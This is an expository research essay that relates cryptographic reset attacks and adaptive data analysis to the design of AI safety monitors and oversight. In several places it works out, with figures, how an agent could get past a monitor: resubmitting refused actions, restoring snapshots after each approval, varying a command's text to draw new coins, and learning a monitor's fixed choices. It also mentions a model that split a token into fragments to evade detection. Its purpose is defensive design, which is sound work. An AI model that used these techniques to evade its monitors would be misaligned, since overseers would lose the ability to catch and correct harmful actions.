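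In the example with two networks, the prover sends a C made from A, and the verifier asks about B. The prover then resets the verifier and sends a C made from B. Previously, the verifier was certain to ask about B again. Now the new C leads to a new coin toss, so the prover's chance of success is back to 50%, as in an ordinary retry.

The prover can still reshuffle B as many times as it likes. Each version has a 50% chance of passing, so the prover will find one that passes after two tries on average. The function keeps the prover from using what it learned in earlier sessions but doesn't limit the number of tries, so the original protocol's error probability must be small enough that repeated tries are still unlikely to succeed.

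The method needs a public-coin protocol, in which the verifier sends only random strings, and the number of rounds must not grow with *n*. The paper applied the method to a protocol that Barak had just devised and obtained resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments for every claim in NP, assuming that collision-free hash functions exist. A hash function is collision-free if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

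### How much *m* messages can gain

Suppose the original protocol has *c* rounds and a soundness error of δ, and a resetting prover sends *m* messages across all its sessions. Barak and colleagues prove that the prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted is at most δ × *m*ᶜ, plus a negligible amount for the difference between a pseudorandom function and a truly random one.

The proof shows that anyone who could do better than this could also break the original protocol without any resets. It uses a go-between that has one ordinary session with the original verifier and runs the resetting prover as a program on its own computer. The go-between plays the part of the resettable verifier for that program.

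The argument is simple for a protocol with one round. The program makes *m* attempts, each with a different commitment. The go-between picks one of the *m* at random, forwards it to the real verifier, and passes the real challenge back to the program. It answers the other attempts with random challenges of its own. The program can't tell which challenge is real, because challenges in a public-coin protocol are random strings. If the program gets some attempt accepted with probability ε, the go-between has at least a 1 in *m* chance of having forwarded that attempt, so it fools the real verifier with probability at least ε/*m*. In the original protocol, no one can fool the verifier with probability greater than δ, so ε is at most δ × *m*.

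With *c* rounds, the go-between has to choose *c* messages to forward before it knows which session will succeed. It picks *c* positions at random from the *m*. When the program repeats the opening of an earlier session, the go-between repeats its earlier replies, so a message counts only the first time it appears. All *c* guesses are right with probability at least 1/*m*ᶜ, which gives the bound.

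To justify using a pseudorandom function, Barak and colleagues have to show that a prover who did better against it than against a truly random one could be used to distinguish the two. This requires detecting that the verifier has accepted a false claim, and there may be no efficient way to recognize one. They therefore start from an argument of knowledge, a protocol that allows a certificate to be extracted from any prover that succeeds. A session that ends in acceptance but yields no certificate then shows that something is wrong.

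The table applies the bound to several cases.

| Error in one session | Rounds | Messages sent | Upper bound on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 | 2²⁰ (about a million) | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 3 | 2²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 4 | 2²⁰ | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 0.05% | 1 | 20 | 1% |

In the second row, (2²⁰)³ is 2⁶⁰, which cancels 60 of the 80 factors of two. The true limit is slightly better because the *c* messages have to come in order, which divides the bound by about six for three rounds. The fourth round in the next row cancels the remaining 20 factors. Because the loss grows this way with each round, the repair requires a constant number of rounds. Otherwise, the loss could outgrow any negligible error.

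The fourth row describes a monitor that has a 5% chance of missing any given bad action and gives a single verdict on each. After twenty attempts, the upper bound on the chance of at least one miss reaches 100%. The actual chance would be 64% if the verdicts were independent, but the bound holds however they are related. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a miss over twenty attempts, an overseer would need a monitor that misses no more than one bad action in 2,000.

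### Searching for a lucky challenge

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part in it. To convince everyone, the prover needs a proof it can publish, which the Fiat-Shamir transformation provides. It computes each challenge from the conversation so far, much as in the repair, but with a public hash function instead of a secret key. The prover can then produce the challenges itself and publish the finished conversation, and anyone can check the challenges. Many digital signatures work this way, as do the compact proofs that some blockchain systems rely on.

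Because the function is public, a cheating prover can try one commitment after another on its own computer, without contacting a verifier, until one produces a challenge it can answer. Cryptographers call this grinding. Nobody sees the failed attempts, and only the prover's computing power limits their number, so designers have to assume an enormous number of them. According to StarkWare's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARKs*, a system with 96 bits of security gives an attacker who does 2⁸⁶ units of work at most a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of success. An AI agent with its own copy of a monitor could similarly test versions of an action in private and submit only one that usually passes.

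Splitting a check into several rounds can make grinding much easier. Suppose a protocol has four rounds, and in each one a cheating prover has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of getting a challenge it can answer. If it must pass all four in one live session, it succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. A grinding prover can retry the first round until it gets a challenge it can answer, which takes about a million tries, then keep that challenge and move on to the second round. It finishes all four rounds after about four million tries, which a laptop can do in seconds, whereas a single round with an error of 2⁻⁸⁰ would take about 2⁸⁰ tries.

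Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, studied when this happens. If a prover computes the hash *Q* times against a protocol with μ challenges, the general loss is about *Q* to the power μ, divided by μ to the power μ. Repeating a short protocol μ times in sequence comes close to that worst case. But they proved that the loss is only *Q* + 1, however many rounds there are, for a large family of "special-sound" protocols, in which a suitable set of accepted conversations with different challenges is enough to reconstruct the prover's certificate. Even these protocols lose this advantage when many copies are run side by side to strengthen them, because the prover can retry one round until it gets lucky on some copies, then retry later rounds for the rest. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz,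 2020) showed that the general loss roughly squares if the prover has a quantum computer, which can search faster.

A protocol called FRI helps secure hundreds of millions of dollars in blockchain assets. Some projects ran it at 80 or 96 bits of security, measured before the Fiat-Shamir transformation, and nobody had formally shown how much security would remain afterwards. Block, Garreta and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* that little is lost. All such results treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. The known failures with real hash functions involved contrived protocols until Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, described practical attacks on a protocol that people use.

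### Going back to the last success

The attacker who keeps each lucky round and searches only for the next one differs slightly from a resetting prover. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner call this a state-restoration attack. The prover may return the verifier to any state it has already been in, and the verifier continues from there with fresh coins. With unlimited restorations the prover would always win eventually, so the definition counts the total number of rounds it plays, *b*.

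For a protocol with *k* rounds of messages followed by a final random check, Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove how much a cheating prover gains by resetting the checker. If the prover plays *b* rounds in total, its chance of passing is multiplied by at least about *b*/(*k* + 1) and at most the number of ways to choose *k* + 1 items from *b*. The prover can reach the lower bound by starting over each time. Some protocols allow no more than that, while others allow the upper bound. For a three-round protocol with an error of 2⁻⁸⁰ and a million rounds of play, the prover's chance is between 2⁻⁶² and 1 in 24.

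They also describe the attack as a game on a tree. The player picks any point it has already reached, moves along a random branch from there, and wins by reaching a marked point. For every protocol, a simple greedy strategy wins in the fewest rounds on average. The game also describes a developer's program that starts several copies of an agent from saved snapshots, keeps whichever gets furthest, and branches again from there.

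The running example shows how much the snapshots matter. Suppose an agent needs three separate approvals from the probabilistic monitor to send a file out of the company, and each request has an independent 10% chance of approval. In one uninterrupted run, the agent has a 0.1% chance of getting all three. If each refusal sends it back to the beginning, it needs on average 1,000 runs and about 1,110 requests. If it can save its state after each approval and return there after a refusal, it needs on average about ten requests per approval, or 30 in all.

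A protocol can avoid this if every round is strong on its own. Block and colleagues explain this property, called round-by-round soundness, by classifying each state of a conversation as doomed or not doomed. A conversation about a false claim starts out doomed, and the verifier rejects if it is still doomed at the end. The protocol is round-by-round sound if the prover has only a negligible chance of escaping from a doomed state in any one round, whatever it does. If that chance is at most ε, then *b* tries give the prover at most a *b* × ε chance of escaping, no matter how it combines them. Holmgren (2019), in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks*, proved that round-by-round soundness is equivalent to soundness against state restoration.

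The agent seeking three approvals escapes detection with probability 10% at each stage, so this bound gives no guarantee after ten requests. Adding more stages of the same kind would not improve the bound. Each would add about ten requests to the agent's task, but an agent that can save its progress doesn't have to pass every stage in one run, so the product of the miss rates doesn't limit its chance of success.

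### Putting a price on each attempt

When designers can't limit the number of attempts, they can make each one take more computation. Starknet's *Technical Overview* describes how a blockchain system does this with proof of work. After committing to its messages, the prover must find a number that, hashed together with the state of the conversation so far, produces an output beginning with a required number of zero bits. It learns which parts of its proof the verifier will check only after finding this number. If 20 zero bits are required, the search takes about a million tries. An honest prover does this search once, but a cheating one must repeat it every time it changes a commitment to try for a more favorable challenge.

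Cardano's *CIP 0161* proposes requiring similar extra computation on another blockchain, where attackers could try to bias the shared randomness by testing many alternatives. The work would take an ordinary participant about ten minutes at a time, while an attacker would need roughly ten billion times as much computation as before.

These schemes work so well because an honest prover succeeds on its first attempt. A monitor with false alarms sometimes forces honest agents to retry too. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest agent needs about 1.05 attempts per action on average, while an agent whose bad action has an independent 10% chance of passing each time needs ten. A waiting period or fee for each attempt would therefore burden the bad agent about nine and a half times as much as the honest one. That difference may be useful, but it is far smaller than in cryptography, where a cheating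 prover with a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of passing each time needs 2⁸⁰ times as many attempts on average as an honest one.

### Resets on both sides

Cryptographers had already studied the opposite attack, in which the verifier resets the prover to extract its secrets. Protocols that withstand this attack are called resettable zero-knowledge. Barak and colleagues conjectured that one protocol could protect both parties. Deng, Goyal and Sahai confirmed this in 2009 with a zero-knowledge argument that stays sound when the prover resets the verifier and doesn't reveal the prover's secrets when the verifier resets the prover. Chung and colleagues later built such a protocol assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is about the weakest assumption that useful cryptography can be based on.

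Goyal and Maji, in *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols*, extended protection against resets for every party from zero-knowledge protocols to most joint computations. They also stress that a protocol that survives resets can be converted into one whose parties keep no state, so that each computes its next message from the incoming one alone. Conversely, a monitor that receives an action, returns a verdict and keeps no record has in effect been reset after every request, even if nobody has restored a snapshot.

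### What carries over to AI monitors

The cryptographic results apply most directly to a monitor's randomness and memory. If restoring a sandbox also restores the monitor's random seed, the agent can exploit a verdict it has already seen, as the prover did with the two networks. If the monitor draws new randomness after each restoration, the agent can still mount a state-restoration attack, but it must rely on luck. Using a pseudorandom function with a secret key would bring the first case close to the second, provided that the agent can't read the key. All these attacks would achieve little against a monitor that remembered the first failure and acted on it, which is why the definitions all assume a verifier with no memory of other sessions.

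The number of attempts also matters for AI monitors. Every bound in this literature depends on a count, whether *m*, *Q* or *b*, and the guarantees disappear if that count is unlimited. A denial cap, which stops the agent or calls a person after a set number of refusals, limits the count as long as a reset can't erase it. Even a cap of three is useful only if the error per attempt is small. With a 5% miss rate on every bad action, three attempts give the agent a chance of up to 15% of getting one past the monitor.

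The cryptographic notion of a claim is harder to apply to monitoring. The claim that a network has a valid three-coloring is either true or false, and a certificate settles it, but whether a command is harmless depends on what the files contain, who asked for the command and what happens next. People may disagree about it even with all the facts. Barak and colleagues needed an argument of knowledge because their proof had to detect when a verifier had accepted a false claim. An overseer usually has no comparable way to detect that a monitor has just approved something bad.

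A monitor's error also can't be treated as negligible. In cryptographic terms, a 10% miss rate is about 3.3 bits of security, compared with the 80 or 96 bits of the blockchain systems, and raising a security parameter won't make it vanish. Even that figure applies only if the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each bad action. If it always misses the same tenth of them, its soundness error in the cryptographic sense is 100%, because it always accepts certain false claims. An agent that finds one of these claims needs no resets, and a pseudorandom function won't stop it.

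Cryptographers can strengthen a weak check by repeating it, as in the coloring example, because each repetition uses independent coin flips. If monitors' errors were also independent, 25 examinations with a 10% miss rate would bring the chance that all of them missed a bad action below 2⁻⁸⁰. But rerunning one model doesn't remove its consistent errors, and different models share many of theirs, as the nine in Kohli's panel did.

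## Should a monitor's random choices be fresh each time or fixed, and what does each verdict reveal?

A monitor that makes a fresh random choice each time gives a refused command another chance whenever the agent resubmits it. A monitor with fixed random choices keeps refusing the command, but the agent can learn those choices by watching the monitor's verdicts. The agent can't learn fresh choices in advance because the monitor doesn't make them until the action arrives.

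### An early test on image classifiers

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued for fixed random choices in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They studied defenses against adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Many of these defenses add random noise to an image before classifying it, so an attacker can resubmit the same image until the noise happens to be favorable. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

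The argument is the same as for repeated attempts against a monitor. If a classifier that draws fresh noise each time labels an image correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ, which falls as *N* grows unless *p* is 1. With one fixed noise pattern, the classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so its chance of being right all *N* times, averaged over noise patterns, stays at *p*.

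Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a defense called randomized smoothing. The defense classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Under repeated submission, fresh noise did worse than fixed noise at every size, including the 100 copies per vote that the defense's inventors had used.

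A more capable attacker uses knowledge of the classifier to adjust the image step by step in ways that will mislead it. Against this kind of attack, randomized smoothing did about equally well with fresh and fixed noise once each vote used at least five copies. A second defense also did about equally well with either. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to clean it up, which should remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Under attack, DiffPure labeled 88% of images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise.

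Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning step, which isn't random, and advised designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. The 21-point drop is partly evidence against that advice. The attack could tailor its changes to the single noise pattern it had to defeat, much as a resetting prover tailors its next commitment to a challenge it has already seen.

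However, the drop may overstate the value of fresh noise. Randomness interferes with the attacks that testers use, so some of the 88% may reflect flaws that the attack failed to find. Repeated submissions would also reduce the advantage. If every attacked image had the same 12% chance of being mislabeled on each submission, DiffPure with fresh noise would label an image correctly three times in a row only 68% of the time, which is about the fixed version's accuracy on the first submission. Reaching that level would take more submissions if the errors were concentrated on certain images.

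Randomized smoothing also mathematically guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter its label. According to the paper, this guarantee fails if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. In its tests, though, attackers who knew the noise did about as well as those who didn't.

### What repeated tests of language models show

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a language-model monitor. The closest evidence comes from studies that send a model the same request several times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models' own refusals of harmful requests this way. The average flip rate between runs with different random seeds was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model complied at least once, the median expected number of queries before the first success was two. That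 median excludes prompts that a model always refused, so it covers only the cases where repetition works.

Separate safety judges vary less, and some hardly vary. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent moderation cases to several judges, then sent each case twice more, unchanged. The general-purpose language models changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts. Jev, the specialized grading model, changed 1.0% on one task and none on another, where Llama Guard 3, a classifier built for safety screening, also changed none. Choosing a purpose-built classifier may therefore remove most of what an agent gains by resubmitting identical input, even before the designer decides whether the monitor's random choices should be fresh or fixed.

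The complaint about testing also applies to language models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times on the same model and found enough variation to change how a researcher might interpret the result. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that most of its safety evaluators had the same temperature-zero instability that Ayyagari measured, and suggested averaging repeated runs. Averaging gives a tester a better estimate of a monitor's miss rate, but it doesn't help a deployed monitor that gives one verdict per attempt.

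### Computing the coins from the action

A monitor can get much of the benefit of both fresh and fixed coins by computing its coins from the action with a pseudorandom function and a secret key, as in the repair for resettable verifiers. To audit 10% of actions, the monitor converts the function's output to a number between 0 and 1 and audits the action if that number is below 0.1. A language-model monitor can use the output as the seed for its word choices. A repeated action gets the same coins, but the agent can't predict the coins for a new action without the key.

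*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to count the distinct items in a long data stream when an adversary chooses each item after seeing the latest estimate. The algorithm applies a keyed function to every item before counting it. Repeating an item doesn't change the count, and each new item looks random, so seeing the estimates doesn't help the adversary choose items that would make the count wrong. The protection takes almost no extra memory.

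For that count, two items are either identical or different. The new variants an agent uses to get around a monitor's fixed coins also work against coins computed from an action's exact text, because adding a space to a command changes those coins. Ten versions with different spacing would give the agent ten new draws and, in the running example, its 65% chance again. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (2012) shows that this weakness can be severe. Its attack on a family of compact data summaries never repeats a query, so it succeeds even if the algorithm fixes its random choices separately for every possible input.

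The monitor therefore has to recognize trivially different versions of an action as the same one. It can put each action into a standard form before computing the coins, by removing extra spaces and comments, writing out file paths in full, and decoding encoded text. It can also group actions by their expected effects, such as which file will change or which address will receive data. If this reduces the ten versions to two groups, the agent gets two draws instead of ten, and its chance falls from 65% to 19%.

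Converting programs to a standard form won't catch every disguise, because no program can decide in general whether two other programs do the same thing. OpenAI's internal model, which split a token into fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, would probably have gotten past a standardizer that processed only the program's text.

Grouping actions too broadly lets an agent learn the coins again. Suppose the coins for an audit depend only on the address that will receive a file. An agent could send a harmless file there first. If it can tell whether an audit took place, perhaps from a delay, it knows whether the next file to that address will be audited too. Broad groups are safer when the agent can't detect audits. However, they also make false alarms affect more of an honest agent's actions, because an alarm caused by unlucky coins will recur for every action in the group until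 a person overrules it.

The key has to stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it or restore an old copy. Changing the key regularly limits the damage from a leak, but each change gives every refused action a new draw. If the key changes daily, an agent that can wait ten days gets ten draws.

### Why identical inputs can still get different verdicts

Computing a seed from the action works only if the same model with the same seed always produces the same output, which often isn't true of models on shared servers. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

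Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. Servers group requests from many users into batches, the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different sizes. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a monitor's calculations. Sometimes that changes a word, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ too. People often blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the lab points out that a language model's usual calculations give identical results whenever the server processes exactly the same batch of requests.

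*The Unseen Variable* describes the lab's test, in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The lab then replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of this fix for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

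*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of words, not differences in rounding or batching. A monitor with keyed coins therefore needs both a fixed seed and a way to remove those differences.

Making output repeatable can slow a server down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling eleven requests at once, and only one required deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary and gets repeatable results with less overhead through padding and scheduling.

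Replacing the routines may not be enough, either. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and cache control what the routines receive, so the whole system has to be deterministic. *DiFR* (2025) notes that exact repeatability depends on keeping the model, the software and the type of chip the same, while real deployments often mix several. Moving a monitor to different hardware could therefore change its verdicts in the closest cases, as a new random draw would.

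An overseer can avoid most of this by storing the monitor's verdict on each standardized action and returning it whenever the action comes up again. This requires keeping a record of the verdicts across resets, while keyed coins require keeping only the key.

### How many questions a fixed sample survives

When a monitor reuses its random coins on different actions, each verdict can reveal something about the coins that helps the agent choose its next action. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) identifies two cases in which an algorithm can safely use the same coins for many inputs. In the first, all the inputs are fixed in advance. In the second, each input has a single correct output that the algorithm gives with high probability, so the output reveals almost nothing about the coins. Similarly, if a monitor would refuse a plainly destructive command whatever its coins,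 the refusal reveals little about them. Verdicts on borderline actions reveal more because they depend on the coins.

Statisticians have the same problem when they reuse data. A random sample from a population acts as a set of fixed coins, and each answer an analyst gets from it reveals some of its quirks. If the analyst chooses later questions based on earlier answers, the results may describe the sample but not the population. The study of this problem, adaptive data analysis, grew out of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

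*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly reusing a holdout set, meaning data kept aside for testing, can mislead an analyst. In its simulation, each of 20,000 data points had 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by coin toss, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. Half of the points were for training and half were the holdout set. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout set. The measured accuracy was over 63%.

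The analyst could avoid this by collecting new data for every question, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. The analyst could also add random noise to each answer, which hides the quirks of individual data points. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved that a better randomized method needs far less data than earlier analyses of added noise required. The table shows how many samples each approach needs to answer *k* questions, each to within α of the truth. The last column applies these formulas to 10,000 samples and an error of 5 percentage points. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors, so its figures are useful mainly for comparison.

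| Approach | Samples needed | Questions that 10,000 samples can answer |
|---|---|---|
| New samples for every adaptive question | *k*/α² | 25 |
| One sample with noisy answers, earlier analysis | √*k*/α² | 625 |
| One sample, method of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √*k*/α + 1/α² | about 230,000 |
| All questions fixed in advance, plain averages | log *k*/α² | about 70 billion |

The third row is close to the best possible for arbitrary questions about an unrestricted population. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, showed that no efficient method can answer more than roughly *n*² adaptive questions from *n* samples, under a standard assumption about what computers can't do efficiently. The last two rows differ only because the analyst sees each answer before choosing the next question.

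A monitor might judge actions by comparing them with a secret set of labeled examples. If it always uses the whole set and reveals exact scores, an agent can find actions that pass because of gaps in the examples. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proved that drawing a new random subsample for each question protects well enough without added noise, if each answer has only a few possible values. The number of labeled examples has to grow with *w*√(*T*|*Y*|), where *w* is the size of the subsample, *T* the number of questions and |*Y*| the number of possible answers.

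Suppose the monitor has 10,000 secret examples and draws ten of them for each action. Ignoring constants again, it could give about 500,000 yes-or-no verdicts before its pool was compromised. If it discarded each example after one use, it could give only 1,000. If it also explained its verdicts, with 200 possible responses in total, it could safely reuse the pool for only about 5,000 verdicts. Real monitors that explain their refusals in free text have far more than 200 possible responses.

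These theorems protect the secret sample, but an action that the monitor would miss whichever ten examples it drew still gets through every time.

### Giving an informative answer only occasionally

Competition organizers have to deal with contestants who learn from their scores. On Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, contestants submit predictions and see their scores on part of a hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, 400 random submissions should raise the public score to about 57%, while accuracy on any other data stays at 50%.

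Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Most submissions then reveal very little, and the Ladder can announce only a limited number of improvements because scores can't exceed 100%. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the attack causes an error in ordinary scores that grows with √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error is at most about (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/3), so even a very large number of submissions adds little error.

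Most contestants don't attack the leaderboard. In a real contest with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams, ordinary scores showed little sign of overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. Copies of an agent that share what they learn would create the same problem for a monitor that keeps a separate record for each copy. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on test examples that never contributed to a published score. The equivalent for AI agents would be an offline monitor whose verdicts never reach them.

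Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, limits informative answers in a different way. It compares each result on the training data with the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that. If they disagree, the analyst gets a noisy version of the holdout result and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. For 10,000 samples and a 5-point error, the budget is about 625, roughly the same as the figure in the table. But only disagreements use it up, so a careful analyst can ask far more questions. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout gave an accuracy close to the true 50%.

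A denial cap works much like this budget. Dwork and colleagues analyze a simpler yes-or-no version by counting the possible histories of answers, and the same method works for a monitor whose random choices are fixed. Before its twentieth action, an agent has seen 19 verdicts, with 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sequences. If the third refusal ends the run, an agent that gets this far can have had at most two refusals, which leaves 191 possible sequences.

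Suppose the coins have at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing any bad action chosen in advance. An agent that adapts to the verdicts could choose a different twentieth action for each sequence of earlier verdicts, so the chance that the coins miss its choice is at most 191 in a million with the cap and 52% without it. Most agents' chances would be well below these limits. With fresh coins, or with keyed coins and an action the monitor hasn't seen before, the limit for that action would stay at about one in a million. If the coins miss 10% of bad actions, counting the possible sequences gives no useful guarantee, even with the cap.

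Ben-Eliezer and colleagues propose a method called sketch switching. It runs many copies of an algorithm, each with its own random coins, but publishes only one copy's estimate at a time. It repeats that estimate until the true value has changed noticeably, then switches to a copy whose coins have never influenced a published answer. The number of copies needed depends on how often the answer can change. A count that only goes up can grow by 10% about 145 times between one and a million, so roughly 145 copies are enough, however many updates the adversary sends.

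The method is less efficient if an adversary can make the value rise and fall repeatedly. Known attacks defeat a large class of algorithms that keep the same random bits throughout such a stream. The algorithms that got around this obstacle in 2026 draw new random bits as they run. Gribelyuk and colleagues have since reduced the memory needed for one standard statistic to nearly what it would be without an adversary.

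### When the agent can see which actions are audited

Even when a monitor makes fresh random choices, its spot-checks can mislead the overseer if the agent sees which actions are examined. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) gives an example in which an adversary submits numbers between 0 and 1 and a sampler keeps each one with a fixed probability. The adversary starts with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the adversary next submits the middle of the remaining range above it. If the sampler skips the number, the adversary submits the middle of the remaining range below it. Every new number is therefore larger than all those already kept and smaller than all those skipped. If the sampler keeps 100 of 1,000 numbers, they will be the 100 smallest.

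An agent using this strategy couldn't predict or avoid any individual check, so it would still face a 10% chance of an audit on every bad action. But the strategy makes any estimate based on the sample less reliable, such as the typical size of the agent's file transfers. The attack requires extremely fine distinctions between numbers, which have about 1,000 binary digits after 1,000 rounds.

If the overseer only wants to know how often an agent's actions fall into certain categories, a moderately larger sample is enough. By Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's formula, a random sample of about 8,500 actions can estimate the share in each of 1,000 categories, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within five percentage points. This holds for any number of actions and any strategy, even if the agent sees every audit decision as it happens.

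## What can an overseer gain by resetting the AI instead?

An overseer can usually reset an AI agent more easily than the agent can reset its monitor. The agent is software, so the people running it can save its state, run it again from the same point, and question copies that share no information with each other. Repeated runs help the overseer find rare misbehavior. If an agent would misbehave in some situation 1% of the time, the misbehavior probably won't appear in a single run, but it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs from the same snapshot, each with fresh randomness.

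If the agent's random choices stay fixed instead, it does the same thing in every run until the overseer changes something. The overseer can then collect two answers that the agent would never give together in a single run. Resettable zero-knowledge protocols withstand this attack.

### Keeping a secret through resets

The prover in a zero-knowledge proof must toss coins, unless the verifier could easily have settled the claim alone. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) asked whether the prover can still keep its secret if it has to reuse the same coin tosses every time. In their model, the verifier can restart or copy the prover as often as it likes and talk to the copies in any order, while the copies run without information about one another.

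Every zero-knowledge protocol known at the time failed this test. In the zero-knowledge version of the coloring protocol, the prover randomly swaps the three colors before sealing the envelopes, so opening one link shows only that its two ends have different colors. After a reset, a prover with fixed coins makes the same swap and seals the same envelopes. The verifier can therefore open a different link each time until it has the color of every point, using a number of resets proportional to the number of points.

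A pseudorandom function alone doesn't repair this protocol, because the prover seals the envelopes before the verifier picks a link. Canetti and colleagues started from a protocol in which the verifier first commits to all the links it will ask about. The prover then applies a keyed function to that commitment and uses the output to swap the colors. After a reset, the verifier gets the same answers if it repeats its commitment, but if it commits to other links, it gets colors from a new swap, which it can't combine with the earlier ones. This step gave a somewhat weaker guarantee than zero-knowledge. They combined it with a longer protocol to obtain resettable zero-knowledge proofs for every claim in NP, assuming that computers can't calculate discrete logarithms quickly.

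The answer is therefore yes, but only if the verifier has to commit to its questions in advance. An overseer questioning an AI agent has no reason to accept that condition.

### Two answers to one commitment

Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*, show what a reset can reveal in a protocol without this protection. A smart card proves its identity by showing that it knows a secret number *s*. Everyone knows a number *N*, the product of two primes, and the remainder *u* that *s*² leaves when divided by *N*. With *N* = 77 and *s* = 10, *u* is 23. A real *N* has hundreds of digits, and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find *s* from *u* without knowing the two primes. The protocol has three steps:

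1. The card picks a random number *r*, say 5, and sends the remainder of *r*², which is 25. This is its commitment.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends 0 or 1.
3. For 0, the card sends *r*, and the verifier checks that 5² is 25. For 1, the card sends the remainder of *r* × *s*, which is 50, and the verifier checks that 50² and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder (36).

Neither answer alone reveals *s*, because *r* is random and multiplying by it hides *s*. But a verifier that can reset the card to just after it sent 25 can get both answers, 5 and 50, and divide 50 by 5 to find the secret, 10.

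The protocol is both convincing and vulnerable because anyone who has the answers to both questions can work out *s*. A card that doesn't know *s* can therefore prepare for only one question, so it fails half the time. Cryptographers use the same idea to define knowledge, saying that a prover knows a secret if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can obtain the secret by running the prover, resetting it and asking again.

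Barak and colleagues point out that a resetting verifier has the same power as this extractor, so it can obtain whatever the extractor can. Under the standard definition, then, no protocol can both prove knowledge of a hard-to-compute secret and protect that secret from resets. They get around this by also giving the extractor the prover's program, which a resetting verifier doesn't have, and build protocols that do both.

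AI overseers also differ in how much access they have. A customer who uses a model over the internet can only rerun it, while the company that trained it also has its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Even with the weights, the company couldn't use a cryptographic extractor on an ordinary language model, because an extractor depends on the exact structure of a protocol.

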